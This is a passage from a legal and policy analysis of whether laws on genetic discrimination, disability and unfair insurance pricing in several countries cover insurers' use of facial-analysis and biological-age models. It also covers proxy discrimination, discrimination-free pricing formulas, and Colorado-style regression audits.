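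A genetic predisposition and a diagnosed disease can be hard to separate because doctors often use the same name for both. Someone can test positive for Huntington's disease decades before any symptoms appear. The Australian Treasury says that information about the test remains protected in such cases, but a clinical diagnosis based on medical assessment and symptoms is not protected. Tiller (2025), a genetics policy researcher at Monash University who wrote to the Treasury on behalf of more than 60 organisations, argued that the bill should state explicitly that a diagnosis requires signs or symptoms. She gave the example of Lynch syndrome, an inherited predisposition to cancer. People with it form bowel polyps about as often as everyone else, so finding a polyp does not show that the predisposition has become a disease.

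Syndrome-recognition software makes this distinction even less clear, because it uses existing features to predict illnesses the person may not have. If the applicant in case 2 has Noonan syndrome, a geneticist might recognise it on sight from the shape of her eyes. An insurer could therefore argue that it has merely noticed an existing condition. But the insurer is concerned about claims for the heart disease that sometimes accompanies the syndrome, and the photograph does not show whether she has that disease.

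The American and Australian rules draw the line between visible and predicted conditions in different places. Under the federal regulations on GINA, a disease is "manifested", and therefore not the person's own genetic information, if a suitable professional has diagnosed it or could reasonably do so. A syndrome that is obvious from a photograph could meet that test even if no doctor has seen the applicant, so stronger evidence from the software weakens the applicant's claim to protection under GINA.

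Australia's exception for diagnosed diseases requires a diagnosis by a doctor who treats the person, based on the person's history, an examination and relevant investigations. An insurer's model is not a treating doctor, so its flag could not remove protection from information that already had it. This would help the applicant in case 2 only if the flag were protected in the first place.

### Insurers may guess but not check

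A responsible insurer would want to confirm the flag in case 2 before acting on it, and a DNA test would often be the best way. All six regimes generally prohibit the insurers they cover from requiring one. In Australia, even recommending a test counts as soliciting protected genetic information. An insurer that suggests a test and then uses the result in underwriting may break the law, while one that relies on the unverified flag probably does not.

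This result is perverse because the law stops the insurer from demanding a test but leaves it free to act on much worse evidence. There is still good reason for the ban, since many people do not want to know whether they will develop an incurable disease, and an insurer should not be able to make them find out. The insurer could still ask for an ordinary medical examination, which might find a heart defect but could not always rule out the syndrome.

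The applicant may be able to rebut the prediction by choosing to take a genetic test. The UK code and Canadian law let her volunteer a negative result, and an Australian insurer may use a result she volunteers if it did not ask for it, has her written consent and does not use it to her disadvantage. But if insurers began surcharging people because of their faces and dropping the surcharge for anyone with a negative result, many would feel obliged to take the test. Tiller raised a similar concern about discounts for people with favourable DNA results. Openly offering to drop the surcharge would probably count as soliciting in Australia, since the Act's definition includes incentives. Soliciting would be harder to prove if applicants learned from brokers that a negative result would remove the surcharge.

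### Epigenetic age

Insurers have also taken an interest in epigenetic age, which is estimated using a test that involves DNA but fits these definitions poorly. Chemical tags called methyl groups attach to DNA and help control which genes are active. Their pattern changes as people age, without altering the genetic sequence. A laboratory can measure this pattern in blood or saliva, and a statistical model uses it to estimate the person's biological age. As with a face model, the gap between this estimate and the person's real age can help predict illness and death.

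Rud and Uberoi say that insurers have embraced these estimates, and cite a 2020 Society of Actuaries white paper on their use in life insurance underwriting. The white paper is better evidence that insurers are interested in the estimates than that they routinely use them. Rud and Uberoi mainly argue that Canada's Act fits the technology poorly. The test analyses marks on DNA, and they think courts would probably apply the Act to it. But they see room for doubt, because the test is not typically used for the purposes the Act lists, such as predicting disease.

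That doubt seems small when the user is an insurer. A life insurer that buys an estimate of biological age wants to know how long the applicant is likely to live, which is close to prognosis. The Act also introduces its list of purposes with "such as", so the list is not complete. Rud and Uberoi have a stronger argument about a newer method that estimates biological age from proteins in the blood. Canada's definition does not mention proteins, so it would not cover the result.

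Suppose three Canadian insurers each conclude that a woman of 50 has a biological age of 58 and charge her the same higher premium. The first tested the DNA in her saliva, the second measured proteins in her blood, and the third scored her selfie, as in case 1. Only the first probably needs her written consent under the Act, even though all three make the same kind of prediction about her health.

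GINA would treat the saliva test differently. The law covers analysis of DNA and proteins only if the analysis detects genotypes, mutations or chromosomal changes, and ordinary age-related methylation is probably none of these. The German Act probably excludes the test as well, because it defines genetic characteristics as genetic information that a person inherited or acquired before birth. So a definition may leave out either the material that the insurer analyses or the kind of fact that the insurer looks for.

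Consent rules also raise a difficulty for family members. Rud and Uberoi point out that Canada's Act requires consent only from the person tested, although fast ageing is partly heritable. A father who volunteers his result might therefore affect how an insurer views his daughter. Photographs raise the same problem. If a syndrome passes from parent to child half the time, correctly detecting it in the father's face means she has a 50% chance of having it, even before anyone looks at her face.

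### Purpose and text

An applicant who wants protection from being flagged for a health risk based on her face would ask a court to interpret "genetic information" according to the law's purpose. She would argue that legislators wanted to stop insurers from penalising people for inherited risks they did not choose and cannot change, and that it makes no difference to her whether the insurer learned about the risk from her blood or her face. She would add that if inference is allowed, insurers can avoid the law by using photographs instead of genetic tests.

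In *What is ‘genetic information’?*, part of an inquiry that reported in 2003, the Australian Law Reform Commission noted that some medical imaging can strongly indicate particular genetic disorders. It preferred to consider the context in which someone uses genetic information rather than fix an exhaustive definition. This was advice to legislators, who have since written definitions.

There is also some evidence that insurers use inference to avoid the rules. In her submission, Tiller described reports from Canada of insurers inferring people's genetic status from their medical care. For example, someone who has a colonoscopy every year from the age of 30 may well have Lynch syndrome. She did not identify the insurers or say how many did this, so her account shows that the method is plausible but not that it is common.

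The argument from purpose is weaker for the applicant in case 2 than for the patient having colonoscopies, because many of these laws have a narrower aim than preventing all discrimination based on inherited risk. Legislators also wanted people to take genetic tests and join medical research without worrying about insurance, which the Australian government gives as the aim of its ban. People have a new reason to avoid testing if an insurer works out a test result from a patient's colonoscopies, but when it scores the face of someone who has never taken a test, her decision about testing has little to do with the score. The argument is stronger under GINA, whose stated purposes are broader and include protecting the public from genetic discrimination.

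An insurer would ask the court to follow the text. The definitions name particular materials and tests, and Congress clearly considered methods other than DNA analysis, because it included proteins and metabolites in GINA. Some penalties are also criminal, with up to five years in prison under Canada's Act, and courts are rightly reluctant to stretch a definition when doing so could send someone to prison.

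A definition based purely on the law's purpose would also be very hard to limit. Genes influence blood pressure, as well as height, skin colour and almost everything else about a person's appearance. If any information about an inherited trait counted as genetic information, a life insurer could hardly ask for an applicant's height. A court could restrict the definition to inferences about specific genetic disorders, which would cover case 2 without covering every inherited trait, but it would have to invent that restriction.

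The statutes better support the insurer's reading. The strongest evidence is from Australia, where the government and Parliament heard about the problem before the law passed. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Comments* (2025) said the draft did not include inferred genetic information and proposed adding information inferred from medical care or "any other indirect method of inferring increased risk or genetic test results". Those words would have covered the flag in case 2.

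Tiller proposed a narrower clause, under which genetic information would not lose protection merely because an insurer had inferred it. That would help the patient having colonoscopies, whose care reveals a test result, but the applicant in case 2 would still have to show that the flag was protected genetic information.

Parliament adopted neither version, though this does not prove that it wanted to allow inference. In the Parliament of Australia's *Key issues*, the Senate committee that examined the bill said that many of the proposed amendments appeared to fit the bill's intent, but that it was unclear whether they were necessary. It recommended passing the bill, and pointed to the government's power to change the definition by regulation and to a review after five years. Still, a court would find it hard to read into the Act words that Parliament had the chance to add and left out.

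European data-protection law uses a more open definition. The GDPR defines genetic data as personal data about inherited or acquired genetic characteristics that give unique information about a person's physiology or health, and that "result, in particular, from an analysis of a biological sample". The words "in particular" leave room for other sources, perhaps including a photograph. The flag is probably health data under the GDPR anyway, so calling it genetic data as well would often add little. But Article 9 lets member states impose further limits on genetic data, so the classification could matter in countries that have done so.

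Australia could protect inferred information without a new Act, because regulations can extend protection to other information. The draft regulations do not do this. They list 14 predispositions, including Lynch syndrome and Huntington's disease, to make clear that these are protected even though their names sound like diseases. The list is not exhaustive, but it covers a predisposition only where the information relates to genetic testing, so the ban would probably still not apply to an insurer that inferred a predisposition from someone's face.

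## Unfair discrimination and disability: when an insurer may use health

Under discrimination law, an insurer's reason for treating an applicant differently usually matters more than the kind of data it used. The law can therefore cover a score inferred from a photograph, even if the score is not a medical record or a genetic test. But health is often a lawful reason for different treatment, so the applicant first has to work out what the photograph is a proxy for.

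If a life insurer may ask about heart disease and charge more for it, estimating the same risk from a selfie doesn't evade a ban on using health. Using a selfie is more of a problem if the score partly tracks the applicant's sex or race, or if the law restricts the use of health itself. EU consumer credit rules, which member states had to apply from November 2026, include such a restriction. Once a set period of at most 15 years has passed since the end of cancer treatment, an insurer may not use the diagnosis against someone who wants cover for a loan. A model trained on cancer patients' faces could still give a former patient a high score, restoring much of the disadvantage that legislators wanted to remove.

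### The American test of unfair discrimination

State law governs most insurance in the United States, and many states have copied the test in the NAIC's *Unfair Trade Practices Act* (2021), a model law. Life insurers may not discriminate unfairly in rates or policy terms between "individuals of the same class and equal expectation of life". Health insurers may not do so between people who present "essentially the same hazard". A life insurer may charge women of 50 and 58 different premiums because their expected claims differ.

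Under the Act, an insurer may not refuse or limit cover because of someone's sex, marital status, race, religion or national origin, however well the trait predicts claims. This provision does not mention prices, and life insurers in nearly every state charge men and women different rates. Property and casualty insurers, which include motor insurers, may not refuse cover solely because of an applicant's physical or mental impairment. A separate NAIC model regulation lets life and health insurers act on an impairment if they have sound actuarial grounds.

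An applicant cannot sue under the model Act itself, so she depends on the state regulator. The regulator must show that the insurer broke the rules flagrantly and knowingly, or often enough to indicate a general business practice. An underwriter's misjudgment of one face might not meet that test, but using software to score every applicant is almost by definition a general business practice.

The NAIC amended the Act in 2024, but the changes came from work on improper marketing of health insurance, according to its *Amendments to the Unfair Trade Practices Model Act (#880)* (2024). State legislators have been more interested in proxies. NCOIL (2026), their association for insurance matters, has a model law on property and casualty rates intended partly to prevent "proxy discrimination". The model law could help the driver in case 4 if a state adopted it, but not the applicants for life insurance.

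### What counts as actuarial justification

An insurer accused of unfair discrimination will usually offer an actuarial justification. Its evidence has to support both the direction and the size of the price difference. The 11% higher death rate estimated earlier from cancer patients would justify an 11% surcharge in case 1 if it also held for insurance applicants. It would not justify the 92% surcharge the woman would pay if the insurer priced her policy as if she were 58.

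Checking whether it holds would take a lot of data. A standard formula gives the approximate number of deaths a study needs to tell two groups apart:

deaths needed = 7.84 ÷ [p × (1 − p) × (ln r)²]

Here p is the share of people in the higher-risk group and r is the ratio between the groups' death rates. The figure 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose an insurer compares 50-year-old women who look 50 with an equal number who look 58. If the ratio is 1.11, the insurer would need to observe about 2,900 deaths, which means following some 900,000 women for a year.

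The much larger effect in case 3 would be easier to confirm. If the 3% of women with the highest scores died at three times the average rate, about 200 deaths would be enough to show it, which would mean following roughly 66,000 women for a year. A large life insurer might manage that, but only if it kept applicants' photographs and insured some of the high scorers in the meantime. If it declined everyone above the cut-off, it would have no claims data on them.

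The law does not require this much statistical certainty. Insurers can often rely on "reasonably anticipated experience" as well as their own claims data, and this can include medical research on similar people, though perhaps not research on cancer patients.

### Disability and the insurance exception

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) forbids businesses that serve the public from discriminating against disabled customers, and it lists an "insurance office" among those businesses. But an exception allows insurers to classify risks in ways "based on or not inconsistent with State law", as long as they do not use it as a "subterfuge" to evade the ADA's purposes (Corada, *Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990*, 1990). The federal rule therefore depends mostly on the state rules on unfair discrimination.

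The Justice Department reads the exception fairly strictly. Its 1991 guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (*28 CFR Part 36, Appendix C*) quotes a congressional report saying that insurers' standards must rest on "sound actuarial data and not on speculation". The department thought this applied to motor insurance too. But it refused to make insurers show applicants their data on request, so an applicant may have to sue to see it.

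Courts have been less consistent about how the ADA applies to insurers. In *Pallozzi v. Allstate Life Ins. Co.* (1999), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the case of a married couple with mental illnesses whom Allstate had refused a $65,000 joint life policy. Allstate argued that the ADA did not cover underwriting, partly because customers do not use their policies inside an insurance office. The court rejected this argument, saying it would also let a bakery refuse to sell bread to a blind person. It let the couple continue their case without first alleging that Allstate lacked actuarial justification, but expressly left open whether the ADA requires insurers to have any. *Safe but Not Sound*, a law-journal article, argues that other courts have read the ADA's insurance exception so broadly that health and disability insurers are almost fully exempt.

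The case closest to photo-based scoring is that of Howard Chabner, who has a rare muscular dystrophy. United of Omaha charged him twice the premium of a non-disabled man, according to DRA's *Chabner v. United of Omaha*, an account by the legal organisation that represented him. According to the judgment in vLex's *Chabner v. Omaha Life*, the insurer had no actuarial data of its own on his condition, and its underwriter turned to outside sources. Chabner won, and won again on appeal in 2000, though under California law rather than the ADA. His case suggests that an insurer needs evidence about people like the applicant, at least in states with a rule like California's.

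The ADA also protects people a company wrongly regards as disabled. Since 2008, this protection has covered anyone a company treats worse because of a perceived impairment, even if the company does not think the impairment limits them, unless it is both minor and short-lived. The applicant in case 2 would probably qualify whether or not she has the syndrome.

She would still have to overcome the insurance exception. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that only 4% of flagged people have the syndrome, and that it triples their death rate. The flagged group would then die at about 1.08 times the normal rate (0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 3). That might support a small surcharge but hardly a refusal.

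A prediction of future illness is harder to bring under the rule on perceived disability. In Shell v. Burlington Northern Santa Fe Railway (2019), a railway refused to hire an obese man because it feared he would develop conditions such as heart disease. A federal appeals court held that the ADA covers perceived impairments that exist now, not ones an employer expects later. Shell was an employment case, but the ADA's definition of disability also applies to insurance.

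### Health insurance in the United States

The Affordable Care Act deals with inferred scores more effectively than any of these rules because it lists the only factors insurers may use to price individual policies. A mortality score is not on the list, so insurers can't justify using it with actuarial evidence, and nobody has to decide whether it counts as health information. The Act also bars insurers from refusing applicants because of their health. Neither requirement applies to short-term policies.

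Age and tobacco use are permitted factors, but an insurer can't substitute a score from a photograph for either. "Age" means the customer's actual age. Federal regulations define tobacco use as use on average at least four times a week within the past six months, so looking like a smoker is not enough. The insurer might question an applicant who says she doesn't smoke if a model predicts that she does, but the surcharge would depend on her actual tobacco use.

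Health insurers also use models to decide which treatments to pay for. Section 1557 of the ACA bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Under that section, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through such tools. It also requires organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure these traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination.

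This rule almost certainly does not cover underwriting. According to the official explanation on GovInfo, some commenters wanted it to cover pricing, benefit design and enrolment, but the health department limited it to tools that support clinical decisions, including those for approving treatment in advance and judging whether it is medically necessary. The rule would probably apply to a health insurer that used a survival score to refuse a cancer patient an operation, but not to a life insurer that used the same score to refuse her a policy.

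The rule on tools was still in force in June 2026. A Federal Register notice (2026) confirms that a court had struck down only the parts of the wider 2024 regulation that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The rule's protection against racial bias may have weakened since then. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new final rule that removes disparate impact as a way to show discrimination under Title VI, the civil-rights law that section 1557 relies on for race. A patient may therefore find it harder to challenge a tool solely on the ground that it works less well for her racial group.

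### The UK's test of relevant and reliable information

The UK's *Equality Act 2010* also has an exception that lets insurers treat disabled people differently, but with clearer conditions. The insurer must use information that is relevant to the risk and "from a source on which it is reasonable to rely". Its decision must also be reasonable, so a court could reject a harsh decision even when the data behind it are sound.

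Insurers are not allowed to have blanket policies of refusing disabled people or offering them only certain terms, according to Citizens Advice's *Insurance services*. An automatic cut-off that excluded nearly everyone with a particular condition could come close to such a policy.

A vendor's assurance that its model works would be a weak reason to rely on the model. An independent study of insurance applicants would be a much stronger one, even if it could not explain the model. The Act does not require actuarial data, so good medical evidence can also be enough.

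The exception matters only if the applicant has a disability claim. Disability normally means an impairment with a substantial, long-term effect on daily activities, although cancer counts from the start. People can also claim if someone wrongly perceives them as disabled. In Chief Constable of Norfolk v Coffey (2019), a police force rejected an officer with mild hearing loss because it expected her hearing to get worse. The Court of Appeal ruled for her because British law specifically covers progressive conditions. The ruling could help the applicant in case 2 if the insurer believed that she had a progressive syndrome that had already begun to affect her, but a mortality score alone identifies no condition that could progress.

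### Test-Achats and the gap in EU law

EU law bars insurers from using sex to set individual premiums and benefits, even where accurate statistics link it to risk. A 2004 directive introduced the ban but let member states keep exceptions where accurate actuarial data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium kept one for life insurance, and the consumer association Test-Achats challenged it. In 2011 the CJEU struck down the directive's exception, with effect from 21 December 2012, because it could last indefinitely, which contradicted the directive's aim of equal treatment. The court did not find the statistics wrong. The UK removed the matching exception from its Equality Act on the day the ruling took effect.

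Removing sex from a model's inputs does not remove its influence, because the model can use other variables that predict sex (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022, *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*). The European Commission's guidelines allow a factor correlated with sex if it is a genuine risk factor in its own right. A motor insurer may use engine size, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, but may not use the driver's height or weight. By the same reasoning, an insurer that prices with a survival score should at least show that the score predicts deaths among women and among men separately.

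EU directives on race and sex discrimination cover services such as insurance, but the directive on disability discrimination covers only employment. In 2008 the Commission proposed extending disability protection to services, but by 2025 the proposal still lacked the unanimous support it needs from member states. Protection in insurance therefore depends on national law. Germany, for example, lets insurers treat disabled people differently only on recognised principles of risk-based calculation, particularly actuarial assessments that draw on statistics.

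The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities fills little of this gap. Article 25 forbids discrimination against disabled people in health insurance, and in life insurance where national law permits such insurance, and requires insurers to provide both "in a fair and reasonable manner". The EU and the UK are parties, while the United States has signed but not ratified it. The convention does not specify what evidence makes a refusal fair, and the CJEU held in 2014 that its provisions do not have direct effect in EU law. An applicant could use it to argue for a stricter reading of other rules, but probably could not bring a claim under it alone.

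### When nobody can explain the correlation

None of these standards expressly requires an insurer to know why a factor predicts claims. For instance, American motor insurers have long used credit-based scores. The Federal Trade Commission found in 2007 that the scores predicted claims but that there was too little evidence to say why, and most states continued to allow them.

An explanation is still useful because it gives some reason to expect a correlation to continue. Without one, an insurer cannot tell whether a difference like the one between FAHR-Face's Dutch and American patients comes from the people or the cameras. An insurer with years of results for its own applicants could do without an explanation, but an insurer with only a study of cancer patients needs a good reason to think the results apply to its applicants.

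| Standard | Could an unexplained correlation be enough? | Is accuracy for the group enough? |
|---|---|---|
| US unfair discrimination | Yes, if it predicts claims among similar applicants | Generally yes |
| ADA exception | Probably, with sound data | Probably |
| ACA pricing rule | No, because only listed factors count | No |
| UK disability exception | Possibly, after independent testing | Not if the decision is unreasonable |
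| EU rule on sex | Not for sex itself; hard to show for a correlated factor | Not for sex itself |
| UN disability convention | Unclear | Unclear |

Insurers have to rely to some extent on accuracy for a group, because they cannot know which applicant will die next year. The applicant in case 3 has a better objection if the insurer had more specific information about her and ignored it. She might have a high score but normal blood pressure, clear blood tests and no history of smoking. A decision that ignored these facts would be hard to call reasonable under the UK exception.

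### Verdicts on cases 1 and 3

The applicant in case 1 has a good argument under the American test if the insurer prices her policy as if she were 58, because the available evidence supports a much smaller difference. An 11% surcharge would be harder to challenge, although the insurer would still have to justify applying results from cancer patients to her. The ADA probably does not help her, since looking old is not an impairment.

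In the UK, she could claim that the insurer treated her as older than she is. The Equality Act's exception for age in financial services also requires the insurer to use a reasonable source, and a selfie is a poor source for her age when nobody disputes her date of birth. The insurer would reply that it was assessing her health, not her age. That defence would probably succeed, leaving her with no protected trait to rely on unless she was disabled.

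In case 3, no published evidence shows that the score predicts deaths among insurance applicants, so the insurer would struggle wherever it had to provide actuarial justification. But the NAIC's general test for life insurance covers rates, benefits and policy terms, and does not mention refusals. In a state that follows the NAIC model closely, an applicant charged three times the normal premium could therefore have a stronger claim than one who is refused. The rules on impairment do cover refusals, but the score does not identify an impairment.

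Someone with an actual disability would have a stronger case. Chabner's type of muscular dystrophy often weakens the facial muscles, so a model might give a person with it a high score for reasons unrelated to life expectancy. An insurer that declined an applicant because of that score would be acting on a disability without evidence about people who have it.

Applicants in the EU and UK could also have a claim for sex discrimination. Women tended to score higher than men in the FAHR-Face test group, so a single cut-off could exclude more women, even though women generally live longer. The insurer would then have to justify the cut-off, and a study of cancer patients would be unlikely to suffice.

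## Proxy discrimination: definition, arithmetic and tests

A mortality score like the one in case 3 can be higher on average for women than for men even if sex is not an input to the model. That difference is a disparate impact. Whether it is also proxy discrimination depends on why the score predicts deaths. If the model detects signs of illness that are more common among the women in the group, sex is incidental. If the score predicts deaths partly because the model infers sex, the insurer is using sex without recording it. The gap between women's and men's average scores can't show which explanation is correct.

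### Two conditions

*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) sets two conditions for proxy discrimination. A neutral practice must disproportionately harm a protected group, and its usefulness to the company must come at least partly "from the very fact that it produces a disparate impact". Prince's slides for American insurance legislators, *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), give the example of a motor insurer whose model uses whether someone shops at a men's clothing store. Shopping there predicts claims because most of the customers are men, not because it causes accidents.

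An example from Prince and Schwarcz shows how a variable can be a proxy for one trait and not for another. A life insurer uses a model to set prices and charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to BRCA testing. Many members probably joined because BRCA-related cancers run in their families, so membership predicts claims by standing in for genetic risk. The higher price also falls mostly on African Americans, but race is probably not why membership predicts claims. Membership would stop predicting claims if the insurer knew everyone's genetic risk, but would predict them about as well as before if it knew everyone's race instead. The insurer is therefore probably discriminating by proxy on genetic risk, while the effect on African Americans is only a disparate impact.

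Neither condition requires intent, although the older form of proxy discrimination, masking, is deliberate. After legislators banned racial discrimination in the mid-twentieth century, many American banks and insurers refused to serve mostly Black neighbourhoods, which is known as redlining. Almost every discrimination law forbids this because the company is still choosing customers by race. An insurer that discriminates by proxy unintentionally may know only that a variable predicts claims. Critics say insurers do this when they use credit-based insurance scores, although Prince and Schwarcz think the evidence suggests that the scores mostly measure how careful people are.

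The insurer in case 2 knows what its flag means, so if the law restricts use of the syndrome, the insurer is discriminating deliberately. But most genetic-discrimination laws restrict tests rather than the syndrome, so under those laws the facial pattern is not a proxy for a restricted trait. The insurers in cases 1, 3 and 4 could be using a proxy for race, sex or religion without knowing it.

### Will a model always find a substitute?

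Prince and Schwarcz argue that unintentional proxy discrimination by AI is "virtually inevitable" when the law forbids using a trait that is directly predictive, meaning that no permitted data captures its predictive power more directly. Training favors any correlation that reduces the model's errors, whatever the reason for it. If the insurer removes a useful trait, the model can recover some lost accuracy from variables that track it. If the insurer then removes the obvious substitutes, such as family history, the model can combine less obvious ones, such as location and shopping habits.

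This argument depends on the trait adding predictive information that the permitted data lack. The gene variant for Huntington's disease clearly does, because it causes the disease. Sex is a less clear case in motor insurance. Young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, and insurers have found care hard to measure. As more insurers record braking and speed directly, sex should add less information, and a substitute for it will improve a model's predictions less.

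How much inferring race improves a prediction of life expectancy depends on what else the insurer knows. Prince and Schwarcz assume in their Facebook example that income or access to healthcare could explain any difference in life expectancy between racial groups. A model given only a photograph has no data on either, so inferring race would improve its predictions more than those of a model also given a full medical file.

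The data must also contain some trace of the trait. A BRCA1 variant has no recognisable effect on a face, so a model given only selfies can't find a proxy for it, however useful one would be. Prince and Schwarcz had in mind companies with huge and growing collections of data, which are much more likely to contain some trace. A face usually reveals sex, so their argument applies much better to sex in cases 1 and 3 than to most genetic risks.

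Finally, the model needs enough examples, which is a problem for rare traits but not common ones. If the 34,389 photographs behind the FAHR-Face survival model had come from the general population, about 17 would show someone with a syndrome that affects one person in 2,000. That is probably too few for a model to learn the facial pattern while learning to predict deaths.

Photo-based scores do tend to discriminate by proxy, but calling this "inevitable" is therefore too strong. Prince and Schwarcz themselves say it is immensely difficult to identify in advance how likely a particular model is to discriminate by proxy. One reason is that a trait can predict an outcome in several ways at once. Sex predicts life expectancy partly through hormones, partly through habits such as smoking that an insurer can ask about, and partly through social differences that nobody measures well.

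They also doubt that ordinary disparate-impact law would help. Where it applies, a company can usually defend a practice that serves a legitimate business need, and a proxy that predicts insurance claims serves one. American state insurance law generally doesn't allow disparate-impact claims anyway.

### Three prices for the same customer

*A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) expresses the problem as a comparison of three prices. Here x is the permitted information about a customer and d is the restricted trait.

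The best-estimate price is the expected cost given both x and d. It is the most accurate price, but it uses the trait openly.

The price that ignores the trait is the expected cost given x alone. The trait still affects it, because it is an average over people with and without the trait:

price ignoring the trait = sum over d of (expected cost given x and d) × (share of people with x who have d)

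The last term is a guess, based on x, at whether a person has the trait. If most people with a certain x have the trait, anyone with that x pays nearly as much as they would if the insurer knew they had the trait.

The discrimination-free price replaces that guess with a figure that is the same for every customer:

discrimination-free price = sum over d of (expected cost given x and d) × (share of all customers who have d)

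Suppose a restricted trait affects 10% of customers, and the expected cost is 500 for a customer with the trait and 100 for one without it. A facial feature that has no effect on cost itself appears in 20% of customers, and 40% of those have the trait. So 8% of all customers have both the feature and the trait, and another 2% have the trait without the feature.

If an insurer ignores the trait, it charges people with the feature 0.4 × 500 + 0.6 × 100 = 260. It charges the other 80% of customers 0.025 × 500 + 0.975 × 100 = 110, because only one in 40 of them has the trait. The discrimination-free price is 0.1 × 500 + 0.9 × 100 = 140 for everyone.

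| Customer | Share of customers | Best-estimate price | Price ignoring the trait | Discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature and trait | 8% | 500 | 260 | 140 |
| Feature only | 12% | 100 | 260 | 140 |
| Trait only | 2% | 500 | 110 | 140 |
| Neither | 78% | 100 | 110 | 140 |

All three methods bring in an average of 140 per customer, which covers expected claims, but they charge individual customers different amounts. Under the method that ignores the trait, 12% of customers have expected claims of 100 but pay 260 because they look like people who have the trait.

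Under the discrimination-free price, the 90% of customers without the trait each pay 40 more than their expected claims. If a competitor offers 110 to everyone without the feature, those customers will leave, and the first insurer will collect 140 each from the remaining customers, whose claims average 260. An insurer could therefore hardly adopt this price alone, and a rule requiring it would have to bind competitors as well.

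### When the feature has its own effect

Now suppose the feature, which might be a sign of sun damage, adds 50 to a person's expected cost whether or not they have the trait. Ignoring the trait gives prices of 310 with the feature and 110 without it. The discrimination-free prices are 190 and 140.

The difference between people with and without the feature falls from 200 to 50, which is the cost of the feature itself. The other 150 came from the trait. The insurer can therefore keep using the feature, but only for what it contributes on its own.

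People with the trait still pay a higher discrimination-free price on average, 180 compared with about 147 for everyone else, because they are more likely to have the feature (80% compared with about 13%). So the method removes proxy discrimination but leaves some disparate impact, and making average prices equal would require a different method.

Discrimination-free prices do not always match total expected claims. If the feature instead adds 200 for people with the trait and nothing for others, expected claims average 156 per customer, but the discrimination-free prices average only 144. The insurer can close the gap by giving the trait a weight of about 12.7% instead of its actual share of 10%. The weight is still the same for every customer, so it contains no information about any individual. Lindholm and colleagues allow such adjustments.

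In a separate note, Lindholm and colleagues show how far this idea is from other definitions of fairness. They imagine an insurer whose permitted data already contain everything relevant to a claim, so that the restricted trait adds nothing. The price that ignores the trait is then already discrimination-free. But because the trait is correlated with the permitted data, that price fails three common tests of group fairness:

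- **Statistical parity**: prices should have the same distribution in each group.
- **Equalised odds**: among people with the same claims, prices should not depend on the group.
- **Predictive parity**: among people with the same price, claims should not depend on the group.

Lindholm and colleagues point out that, under statistical parity, two insurers could use the same risk factor in the same way and only one would break the rule, because their customers differ. This is a good objection to making statistical parity a general legal standard for insurance, but it doesn't show that unequal average prices are harmless.

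An insurer can quote a discrimination-free price without knowing a new applicant's trait, but it needs data on the trait to build the model. This is a practical problem because, according to Prince and Schwarcz, most American states bar insurers from collecting information such as race.

Two groups have proposed ways around this. Lindholm and colleagues designed a network that needs the trait for only some customers. It learns to predict the trait for the rest and calculates a separate expected cost for each possible value. On artificial data, it did much better than a model trained only on the complete records. In *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026) propose leaving the trait with a trusted third party, which could hold deliberately scrambled answers to protect privacy. The insurer would send its other data to that party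 and get back a pricing model, without learning anyone's race.

### The regression test in Colorado's 2023 draft

Colorado's insurance regulator proposed a test for proxies in September 2023, in a draft regulation on life insurance. According to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026), an insurer would first estimate each applicant's race or ethnicity, then run a regression to see whether approvals or premiums differed by race after accounting for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use. A statistically significant difference would lead to further testing if it also met a threshold of 5% of the average premium or, for approvals, five percentage points.

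The further testing is meant to identify the variables responsible. According to *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026), the insurer would run two regressions on the same outcome, both with the traditional underwriting factors and the non-traditional variables, but only one with race. If adding race changed the coefficient on a non-traditional variable, that would count under the draft as evidence that the variable might contribute to unfair discrimination.

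In the worked example, a regression of claims on the facial feature alone gives a coefficient of 150, the difference between 260 and 110. Adding the trait to the regression reduces the coefficient to zero, because the feature has no effect of its own. In the version where the feature itself adds 50, the coefficient falls from 200 to 50. The drop measures how much of the feature's apparent effect came from the trait.

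However, this works because the outcome is claims, while Colorado's draft used approvals and premiums. Suppose the insurer charges 260 to everyone with the feature and 110 to everyone else. The feature then explains the premium perfectly, and its coefficient is 150 whether or not the regression includes the trait. The test therefore does not detect a clear case of proxy discrimination. When the outcome is premiums, adding race changes a coefficient only if the regression omits part of how the insurer sets its prices and that part is related to race. The Federal Trade Commission's 2007 study of credit-based scores avoided this problem by applying the same method to the cost of claims.

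The American Council of Life Insurers, a trade association, proposed an alternative test in June 2024. As Xin and colleagues describe it, the insurer would look only for racial differences that remained after accounting for its own model's output. That would be a useful check on underwriters who override the model. But if the model contains the proxy, accounting for its output removes the difference that the test should find, so the insurer in the worked example would pass easily.

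### Testing the premiums of 34 insurers

Huang and Hooker found a statistical error in the usual way of running these tests. A pricing algorithm always returns the same price for the same customer, but the standard formulas treat part of each price as random. The error is especially serious when a test compares coefficients from two regressions. Both regressions use the same prices, so their coefficients tend to rise and fall together, and the difference between them varies much less than either one. Auditors who treat the coefficients as independent greatly overstate the uncertainty in that difference.

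Huang and Hooker demonstrated this with 31,382 motor insurance quotes from 34 companies in Illinois, which ProPublica collected for a 2017 investigation. Every quote was for the same imaginary driver at different postcodes, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with no accidents. They tested whether the coefficient on an area's past insurance losses changed when they added an indicator for areas where most residents are not white.

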